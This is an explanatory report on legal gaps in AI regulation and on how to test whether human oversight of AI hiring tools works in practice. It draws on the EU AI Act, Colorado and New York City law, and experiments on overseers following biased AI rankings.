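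EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to pre-empt state law. Its claim about the president is well supported, because he can direct federal lawyers but can't repeal a state statute. The FTC's position is a little less clear, because a federal agency's binding rules can override state law if Congress has authorized it to do so. But a policy statement isn't a binding rule, and a court could disagree with it. By June the administration's efforts had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

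Colorado's experience suggests that a lawsuit can affect a law before a court decides the case. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a judge shielded companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request to block the law. The state's attorney general had joined the request to suspend the deadlines. On 14 May, before any ruling, the governor signed a narrower replacement. The legislature had already postponed the old law once, so it might have weakened the law even without the lawsuit.

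The new law still gives people a right to ask for "meaningful human review" of an adverse decision. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision, and information about the system's inputs and limitations, and must consider the primary evidence rather than default to the system's output. As written, this is at least as demanding as the EU, UK and Californian tests, and a recruiter who confirms rankings without reading them would fail it. But companies have to offer the review only where it is commercially reasonable. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

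The leading proposal in Congress has become more favorable to the states. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would have moved the main requirements of California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on advanced models into federal law (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026)). More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to drop the pre-emption (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)).

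Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state rules for deployers, so Colorado could still regulate the employer. According to a July summary, federal and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026)).

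On 19 November Trahan proposed going further with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. If federal law gave developers a hypothetical five days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour limit would survive, but California's general 15-day limit would be preempted. Deadlines are easy to compare, but it would be much harder to judge whether Illinois's annual audits protect people better than a different federal audit scheme. Broadband Breakfast lists the question of who would make that judgment as open. The full text of the new version hadn't appeared when Trahan released her summary, and the bill's fate now depends on the Congress that meets in January.

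### Why gaps arise

The simplest gaps are about timing. Article 26 doesn't require the employer to give its recruiters any support until 2 December 2027, so applicants rejected before then have to rely on the GDPR and discrimination law.

Other gaps come from thresholds. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it has to do something limited:

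- carry out a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the matter properly;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A tool that converts CVs into a common format could qualify, but the CV-ranking tool can't, because ranking applicants by their likely performance is profiling, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

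The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It has to document its reasoning before selling the system, show it to an authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment removed two items from the registration form, one of them a short summary of why the provider thinks its system isn't high-risk. A trade union can still see which condition the provider relied on, but not the argument for it. An authority can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules, but someone has to suspect this first, which is harder now that the public record contains less information.

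Colorado's threshold has a similar potential loophole. The law covers rankings and scores but excludes tools that only summarise, organise or route information for human review, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. A vendor might replace its ranking with folders marked "strong match" and "other" and claim that it was only organising CVs. That argument should fail, since sorting people into such folders is a classification, but an authority would have to examine what the tool does and not rely on the vendor's description.

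For products, the threshold depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The amended Act's definition excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control. A system that sends lifts to the right floors to cut waiting times would normally not be a safety component, but one that detects someone standing in the doorway would be. As with the forklift's AI brake, the manufacturer's advertising doesn't by itself determine whether a component meets the definition. The Act also no longer treats a product's AI as high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment only because of an issue such as radio interference.

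Gaps can also open between the provider's role and the deployer's. The draft European standard on oversight is mainly for providers, so it may help the vendor design a good override button without specifying how many recruiters the employer needs for oversight. The employer's duty under Article 26 still applies, but neither the employer nor an investigator has an agreed figure for judging compliance. The new joint standards could in principle cover deployers' duties, though only for regulated products. For recruitment, the Commission's planned guidelines on Article 26 are more likely to help.

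The rules exclude some uses altogether. Military use is the best-known example, but private use can be excluded too. A family that asks a chatbot to rank ten applicants for a nanny job isn't a deployer under the AI Act, and the GDPR's exception for household activities may also apply. The family may still have to obey discrimination law. It seems reasonable not to make parents keep logs, although the nanny ranked tenth has lost a job opportunity just as the applicant ranked 412th has.

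Finally, a law may impose a duty without giving the person it protects standing (the right to bring a case) to enforce it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law. A job applicant whose request for human review goes unanswered can report the employer, but if the attorney general's staff are busy with larger cases, the employer may never have to explain why it didn't respond. She could still sue for discrimination if she has evidence of it.

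### Finding the gap in a given case

To find out where protection fails, it helps to work through one decision about one person, in this order:

1. Write down what happened, where and when, and what a person should have done to prevent it.
2. List the laws in force there on that date, and check when the vendor first sold the system.
3. Check each law's exclusions and thresholds. For an Annex III system that the provider says isn't high-risk, look up its registration.
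4. Assign each necessary task, such as explaining the output or staffing the review, to the company that legally owes it.
5. For each duty, find out who can complain, who can sue and who holds the evidence.
6. Look for a substitute wherever a task has no owner or a duty has no enforcer. Contracts, data protection law and discrimination law are the best places to start.

Suppose a different vendor sells a tool in 2028 that only copies applicants' qualifications into a table. The vendor registers it as performing a narrow procedural task. An employer sorts the table and automatically rejects everyone listed with less than five years' experience, including a woman with eight years whose CV the tool misread. A person should have checked the CV before the rejection went out.

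The AI Act is in force by then, but the vendor has no duties under Article 14 if its exemption is valid. Article 26 doesn't bind the employer either, unless the employer has turned the tool into a high-risk system by using it to filter applicants. In that case the employer becomes the provider under Article 25 and must meet all of Article 14. The original vendor would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but Article 25 removes that duty if the vendor clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system. The employer could then be responsible for a design it can't examine.

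An authority might take a year to settle which of these is right. The woman doesn't have to wait, because a computer rejected her without human involvement, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If the employer has a valid contract ground, she can ask for a person to look at her CV. If it has no ground, the rejection was unlawful, and she can complain to the data protection authority or sue for any damage she can prove.

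## Testing whether oversight works in practice

Once an investigator knows which company owes an oversight duty, she still has to prove that the company broke it. Suppose she visits the employer in the hiring example and finds that the two recruiters have training certificates, the stop button works, and the log shows that one of them opened every CV. The recruiters could still be letting most of the bad rankings through, and she couldn't tell from this evidence.

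According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require a human to be present, only "that a human be able to override". It is much harder to establish whether recruiters use that ability well than whether they have it, because in ordinary hiring nobody knows which rankings were wrong.

### Checklists and tests with real overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. With a checklist, an auditor turns Article 14 into items to tick, such as whether the overseer has been trained on the system's limits and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while someone measures whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and correct those outputs accurately.

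A checklist costs little to use, but an organisation can pass it even if its oversight is ineffective. It is also hard to know when the list is complete. Langer and colleagues point out that auditors could keep adding items indefinitely, such as the skills overseers need or how long they may work without a break. The two recruiters would pass a checklist that left out review time but fail one that required three minutes per application.

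A test produces better evidence but costs much more. Someone with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction has to design it and interpret the results. The results may not apply to another workplace, and the organisation may have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. If the vendor retrains its model every three months and one of the two recruiters leaves, last year's result is of little use.

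Langer and colleagues don't estimate the effort either method requires. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) reports times for a related task, auditing a chatbot against several articles of the AI Act. The manual audit took 72 hours. Automated checks reproduced its findings in 18 hours, 14 of which people spent reviewing the failures that the software had flagged. Both audits found that the chatbot had no human oversight. Software can detect a missing review step much more easily than it can detect that a recruiter isn't reading the material under review.

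Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running a test where the checklist gives no clear answer. That seems sensible, since measuring how many errors recruiters catch is pointless if the tool gives them no way to correct one. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. The employer could avoid the suspicion of doing this by writing down a target catch rate before the test.

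Current methods tend to rely on checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements to verification methods, classes supervisory control and audit trails as controls rather than tests. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for compulsory tests while the Act was still a proposal, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. The draft European standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, which could change this if the final text firmly requires such tests.

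### How overseers behave in experiments

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment similar to the hiring example, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). More than 500 people first did timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay borrowed money. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these people, presented as job or loan applicants, and chose one from each pair. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

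Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI didn't remove the bias based on nationality.

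The researchers had told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the AI graded each characteristic, so a professional could see a plus for "male" and a minus for "female". Article 14 requires the vendor to enable recruiters to understand the tool's limits and interpret its output, and these professionals had help with both.

Gaudeul and colleagues don't attribute the result to automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. Overseers can therefore often ignore an AI's advice and still adopt its bias.

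In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), people followed the AI much more closely. The 528 participants, recruited online in the US, had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. That left about a minute for each of the four qualified candidates, a little less than the recruiters' 84 seconds. Two of the four were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The final analysis covered 1,526 of these choices.

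Without AI, or with an unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI with a moderate bias, modelled on real systems, favoured white candidates for high-status jobs 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time. When the AI recommended only one group for those jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were influenced by some of them.

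The qualified résumés were about equally good, so a participant who followed the AI usually wasn't choosing a worse candidate. The discrimination appears only across many choices. The design also made the AI easy to follow, because people have little reason to resist advice when the options are equal. Real recruiters might do better, but data to check this are scarce. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible".

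### Which errors people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people each check ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew which ones people missed.

Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the rules in the instructions to see. A date misread by the CV tool is probably like a typing error. Undervaluing experience in a related profession is more like the errors that required applying the rules, because the recruiter has to understand the job to notice it.

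Participants spent an average of 55 seconds per figure, whether or not they judged it correctly. In a statistical model that allowed for other differences, people who took longer over the whole task did miss fewer errors, but they also changed more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only £0.75. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors.

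Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than people who only had to click "incorrect". Employers often require a written reason for each override because it leaves a useful record, but this result suggests the extra work could also discourage overrides.

Explanations don't reliably help either. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much, but reduced this overreliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. "No nursing licence" is useful to a recruiter because she can check it in seconds, while "Weaker leadership potential" gives her nothing to check and may only make the ranking more convincing. The content of an explanation also matters. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026),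 an experiment on parole decisions, reports a benefit from explanations about fairness.

*Trusting the Tool* also notes that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. The recruiters would have to judge every CV unaided first, which would remove much of the reason for buying the tool.

The evidence on whether time pressure causes automation bias is mixed, and the effect may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology. Spending 84 seconds per application is therefore not enough to establish automation bias. Most experiments on oversight also use artificial tasks and indirect measures, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. These experiments show what can go wrong, but an authority would still need evidence about the employer's own recruiters.

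The amount of review a system needs can also be hard to guess from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If the same were true of two CV tools, an employer would see almost no difference between the vendors' accuracy figures, but its recruiters would have to review about 235 applications a day with one tool and 178 with the other. That would leave them just over three and a half minutes per review with the first tool and more than four and a half with the second.

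### Green's case against relying on oversight

If people are this unreliable, a law that requires oversight may do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2021) argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policy documents from around the world and concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Governments can therefore adopt flawed algorithms with a false sense of security, and the blame for failures falls on frontline staff who had little control over the system.

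Green also argues that giving people the power to override an algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because they often use it badly. In several parts of the US, judges have overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Judges have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The state's supreme court worried about errors and bias in the software but still let judges consider its scores in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. Green replies that if the scores weren't good enough to use without a judge's oversight, there was little evidence that oversight made them good enough.

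Ben Green's "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. If an algorithm is too unreliable to use without constant overrides, Green thinks the agency should improve it or drop it.

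The evidence on human oversight isn't all negative. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, but they treat this largely as a problem of design. In their view, overseers need to receive the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and to have the authority, skills and practical means to step in.

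Green also means something partly different by "human oversight" than Gaube and colleagues do. He uses the term only for a person's judgement at the moment of an individual decision. Their definition includes an analyst who looks at a month of results and could find the kind of discrimination that Wilson's participants passed on. Green's proposal is also a form of oversight, which institutions carry out before anyone uses the system.

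*Better together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, links oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to preventing bias. An applicant may reasonably want a person to answer for her rejection, even if that person is no more accurate than the tool. This argument for oversight is much stronger when a recruiter reads her CV and talks to her than when the recruiter has only 84 seconds for her application.

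The AI Act also doesn't let providers substitute oversight for a sound system. Under Article 14, oversight particularly addresses risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including those on accuracy and data. A vendor can't lawfully sell a badly inaccurate CV-screening tool on the grounds that recruiters will catch its mistakes.

Green's criticism is most convincing where a law relaxes its other safeguards because a human is involved, as the GDPR does by restricting decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It's a weaker argument against oversight duties in general, because an employer could provide the evidence he demands by testing its recruiters.

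### Sixty deliberately wrong rankings

Suppose the employer runs such a test. Over two days, it adds 60 fictitious applications to the queue, each with a ranking that experienced recruiters have agreed is clearly wrong. It keeps the total at 600 a day, so the two recruiters still have 84 seconds per application. They know a test will happen at some point but not when. Because the applications are fictitious, the test doesn't deprive any real applicant of a job.

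The recruiters catch 42 of the 60 wrong rankings, or 70%. With only 60 wrong rankings, luck has a large effect on that figure. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60, or about 6 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of 70%. The interval is about 57% to 80% when calculated with a slightly more accurate method.

Suppose everyone agrees that catching 60% of wrong rankings is weak oversight and catching 75% is good (both thresholds are invented). The interval includes both. Recruiters who catch 60% in the long run would catch 42 or more in about 7% of such tests, and recruiters who catch 75% would catch 42 or fewer in about 22%. If the employer called the oversight good and a trade union called it weak, the test result wouldn't be enough to settle which was right.

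A larger test would narrow the range:

| Wrong rankings planted | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 42 (70%) | 57% to 80% |
| 240 | 168 (70%) | 64% to 75% |
| 600 | 420 (70%) | 66% to 74% |

With 600 planted rankings, the employer could rule out both 60% and 75%. At 30 a day, that would take 20 working days and 14 hours of the recruiters' time, and someone would have to write 600 believable CVs.

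These intervals are calculated as if every ranking were a separate and equally difficult attempt, which is unrealistic. If two recruiters each saw 30 of the 60 planted rankings, one might have caught 27 and the other 15. The overall rate would still be 70%, but an applicant's protection would depend heavily on which recruiter opened her CV. Planting more rankings would make the estimates for these two recruiters more precise, but it wouldn't show how well a replacement would do.

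The mix of errors matters just as much. Suppose the recruiters catch 82% of simple errors and 31% of those that require an understanding of the rules, as participants did in the study by Beck and colleagues. In a test with 46 simple errors and 14 hard ones, they would catch about 42 of the 60, or 70%. With 14 simple errors and 46 hard ones, the same recruiters would catch about 26, or 43%. A company that chooses the errors for its own test can therefore largely determine its score, so an investigator should ask to see the errors.

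The employer also has to count false alarms, because a recruiter who rejected every ranking would catch all 60 wrong ones. Suppose the test also included 540 rankings known to be sound, and the recruiters changed 54 of them. Only 42 of their 96 changes would then be improvements.

Finally, the employer can't tell from the 70% why the recruiters missed the other 18. To measure automation bias, *Stuck on Suggestions* recommends counting the cases in which a person judges correctly at first and then gives in to the AI's wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar measure with people from the US Military Academy and the general public, and found rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The employer could do the same by having the recruiters assess some CVs before they see the ranking.

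It could also give the recruiters three minutes for half of the planted rankings. With 300 in each half, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%. If more time helps, an authority would have a stronger case under Article 26. If it doesn't, the problem may be the vendor's interface or the recruiters' training.

The law sets no minimum catch rate, so even a precise result wouldn't prove a breach by itself, but it would let an authority describe the harm. If the tool misranks 30 applicants a day (another invented figure) and the recruiters catch 70% of these errors, they miss nine a day, or 180 in a month of 20 working days.

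Courts can already judge whether human oversight is real under the GDPR, and the Amsterdam appeal court has rejected a symbolic review on that basis. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* leaves this out when it argues that contracts are the only way to settle the question until late 2027. Contracts are still a practical way for the employer to share the cost of a test. A contract could require the vendor to supply new wrong rankings with every major update, although the vendor would then have an interest in making them easy to spot.

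### Records an investigator should request

Most investigators won't be able to run a test with 600 planted rankings, so they will have to rely largely on the employer's own records, and each type of record can be misleading.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rates | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the tool | A low rate may mean a good system or an inattentive reviewer |
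| Review times | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the CV | A long review may be a page left open during lunch |
| Logs | Who confirmed which ranking, and when | A click doesn't prove that anyone read the CV |
| Training | Whether reviewers learned about the tool's limits | Attending a course doesn't prove that they can spot errors |
| Staffing | How much time there was for each application | Named reviewers may spend half the day on other work |
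| Authority to overrule | Whether reviewers may change a result | Managers may discourage them from doing it |

Override rates are easy to compare, but the investigator can't tell from them alone what share of the tool's mistakes the recruiters catch. Suppose the recruiters override 12 of 600 rankings a day, or 2%. The tool might have made 12 mistakes, all of which they caught. It might equally have made 60, of which they caught 12 and missed 48. To distinguish these cases, the investigator needs an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong. She could get one by having experienced recruiters assess a random sample of CVs without seeing the rankings.

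A better tool may make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua found in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that recruiters with a lower-quality AI spent more time on résumés and were less likely to accept its choice automatically. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters. If the override rate falls after a vendor improves its tool, the tool may be making fewer errors, or recruiters may have stopped looking for them.

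The judges Green describes show that a high override rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. If employers learn that investigators distrust low rates, some may set an override quota, and recruiters would then have to change sound rankings to meet it. The investigator should therefore read a sample of the overrides and check whether they improved the result.

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, lists fields to look for in logs, including the time, the input, the output and the identity of the operator. The log should also identify the version of the AI system. If both recruiters share a login, nobody can tell which of them missed the errors. Without the version, the investigator can't reproduce a ranking after the vendor has updated the model. Logged review times are most useful when they are extremely short, like the 1.2 seconds alleged in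 the Cigna case.

Training records need similar caution. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, by Andrews, quotes the economics researcher Johannes Walter, who says there is little research on how to improve judges' use of AI advice, even though judges are highly trained in their own field. A recruiter's score in a test with planted errors is therefore better evidence than her training certificate.

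The staffing records should show who was responsible for what. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The employer's two recruiters could easily do the same if both can see the whole queue and neither is responsible for a specific part of it.

To find out whether the recruiters have authority in practice, the investigator could ask for the last 20 overrides and check whether a manager reversed any of them. She should also ask for the recruiters' performance targets, because recruiters with a target of 300 applications a day would fall behind if they stopped to question rankings. Interviews can help, preferably without a manager in the room. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they would put their company's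 interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. If the employer has never given its recruiters such guidance, their authority to overrule the tool may exist only in their job descriptions.

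## Choosing between a binding rule and a voluntary standard

Suppose a city council wants every employer to have someone who can correct an AI's bad ranking of job applicants before anyone loses a job because of it. The council can pass a law, encourage employers to follow a voluntary standard, or pass a law that sets the aim and leaves the method to a standard. There is some evidence on how each option works, but most of it is about bias audits, company safety pledges and factory pollution, and hardly any is about human oversight.

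### The case for consensus standards

Mueller and Yoo compare standards with regulation as it works in practice, where legislatures are slow, short of experts and open to lobbying. They conclude that standards are the best of the imperfect options.

One argument for voluntary standards is that the people who build and use AI know best how it fails. Governments struggle to hire such people because companies have paid new AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year. Hiring a few generalists wouldn't be enough, because an expert on medical AI may know little about self-driving cars.

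Supporters of voluntary standards also expect standards bodies to react faster than lawmakers. European lawmakers spent more than a year drafting the AI Act assuming that each system would have one use, then had to rework the draft when ChatGPT appeared. Countries can also share a standard more easily than a law, so a vendor can build one product for many countries. And because standards are voluntary, companies can try several and drop the ones that don't work. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but companies adopted Wi-Fi instead because it was faster and had a longer range.

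Mueller and Yoo answer the main objections as follows:

| Objection | Mueller and Yoo's reply |
|---|---|
| Companies can ignore a voluntary standard | The threat of regulation gives them a reason to adopt strict ones, and general law on discrimination and negligence still applies |
| Large companies dominate the committees | They also lobby legislatures, and their interests often conflict; a committee can require consensus within each group of participants |
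| Companies will choose the most lenient standards body | They risk a public backlash if a stricter and more inclusive standard exists |
| A committee may write a standard before anyone knows what works | It can wait for methods that people have tried, as early internet engineers did |
| Fair procedures make committees slow too | Standards bodies are freer than legislatures to change their procedures |

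The argument from expertise is weaker for human oversight than it looks. A vendor's engineers may know how the CV tool fails, but building AI doesn't qualify them to answer the behavioural question of whether two recruiters will notice the failure.

Standards for the AI Act have been slow to arrive in Europe. The first one reached the Official Journal 41 months after the Commission's request. The EU amended the Act itself in about eight months, from the proposal in November 2025 to July 2026, but the amendment postponed duties, which is easier than working out how to meet them. An industry group that doesn't have to satisfy the Commission might well move faster.

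The argument that voluntary standards can work across borders is stronger for some parts of oversight than others. A stop button can work the same way in different countries. But ISO/IEC 42001 didn't suit the AI Act, so a vendor selling in Europe and elsewhere may still need two sets of documents.

The hardest problem is cost. Mueller and Yoo accept that some standards, such as those on algorithmic bias, impose costs on a company without an immediate benefit to it. Oversight standards are much the same. If a standard required three minutes per application, the employer in the hiring example would need five recruiters instead of two. A rival that ignored the standard would save three salaries, and its applicants would probably never know.

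### The case for binding law

A law also binds that rival. It can impose a fine well above the cost of the three salaries, and it can give the rejected applicant a remedy of her own, which no standard does by itself.

Gupta (2024) argues in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* that companies follow good practice inconsistently when it isn't legally required. Meta, for example, published a description of the training data for its first LLaMA model but not for Llama 2. Several image generators let people create fake election images despite having policies against election misinformation. Within days of a March 2024 report exposing this, Midjourney, one of those generators, started blocking fake images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Publicity can therefore change a company's behavior, but only if someone does the testing and the company cares about the result.

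One objection to binding rules is that they go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Within months, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computing power, and commentators said the threshold would already have been obsolete. California still used the same threshold in SB 53. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by writing a broad duty with no number in it, such as the AI Act's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system.

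But a broad duty makes it harder for companies to know whether they comply. Mueller and Yoo point out that this is hardest on small companies, which can't afford specialists to work out what the law requires. The vendor with a turnover of €8 million, for example, may over-comply, stop selling the tool or hope that nobody checks.

Another objection is that companies will find ways to fall outside the law, for example by appointing a nominal reviewer to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. This is more a reason to word the law better, as the Consumer Credit Directive does, than a reason not to legislate.

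The objection that regulators lack the staff and knowledge to enforce such laws is harder to answer, as New York City found out.

### When law sets the aim and standards supply the method

The AI Act tries to combine a binding rule with voluntary standards. Article 14 sets the aim, and harmonised standards describe how to meet it. When this works well, elected lawmakers decide how much protection people get, and specialists work out how to deliver it.

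A voluntary practice can also come before a binding rule. Gupta notes that social media companies chose to set up complaint systems before the EU required online platforms to have them. For human oversight, a legislature could wait until some employers had tested their recruiters with planted errors, see which kind of test was practical, and then require it of all employers. Applicants would have no protection in the meantime.

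The standard a law relies on may be late, as the EU's oversight standard is. Delaying the law until the standard is ready in effect lets the committee decide when the law starts, but starting without it leaves companies with a broad duty and little guidance. The European Commission could write common specifications instead, but that option won't make the committee work faster, because everyone expects the Commission to avoid using it.

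Critics also object that private committees end up deciding questions of rights. Lawmakers can limit this by settling those questions in the law, as the EU did with the staffing rule in the Platform Work Directive. They could then safely leave technical questions, such as how quickly a stop button must respond, to a committee.

### How New York City's hiring law fared

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have the tool independently audited every year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. The law doesn't require human oversight, but whether it applies depends on how much humans contribute to the decision.

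*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody can tell whether about 95% of employers broke the law, because coverage depends on how an employer uses its tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would be covered. The employer in the hiring example could say that its recruiters give the ranking the same weight as experience and education. If that were true, it would not need an audit, and an outsider has no way to check.

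The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing report might reflect a violation or might be legal. They emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them, which was probably true for some. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This shows that the law changed behaviour, but also that a company can easily limit the change to one city.

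Employers have a good reason to interpret the rules narrowly. Local Law 144 doesn't limit how biased a tool may be, but a bad audit result could help someone sue for discrimination under other laws. American employers commonly use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate shouldn't fall below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%. In a companion study, staff at audit firms said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

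The maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day comes to $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. A large employer could reasonably fear a discrimination case more than that fine. The law also doesn't make clear whether a "violation" means one tool, one job advert or one applicant, which could change the total greatly.

The students searched in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, so these figures might have improved since. But the enforcement record suggests that employers had little reason to comply quickly.

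### What the auditors found at the enforcement agency

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, in its first two years. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

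The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department's review also left out the employers most likely to be ignoring the law, since all 32 companies had published something.

Limited capacity is part of the explanation. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that her department was not an expert on AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work when the law passed. Mueller and Yoo would predict this. But routing phone calls to the right office requires no knowledge of AI, and the department could have asked the city's technology office for help with individual cases. According to the Comptroller, it mostly didn't.

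Mayuga also mentioned that few people had complained. That is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls were misrouted. On its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit, but a rejected applicant rarely knows what software the employer used or how much weight it gave the result.

The researchers who ran the student survey thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints or to investigate all of the potential violations the auditors had found. It cited limited resources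 and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it was unlikely to find such evidence when it rarely investigated without a complaint.

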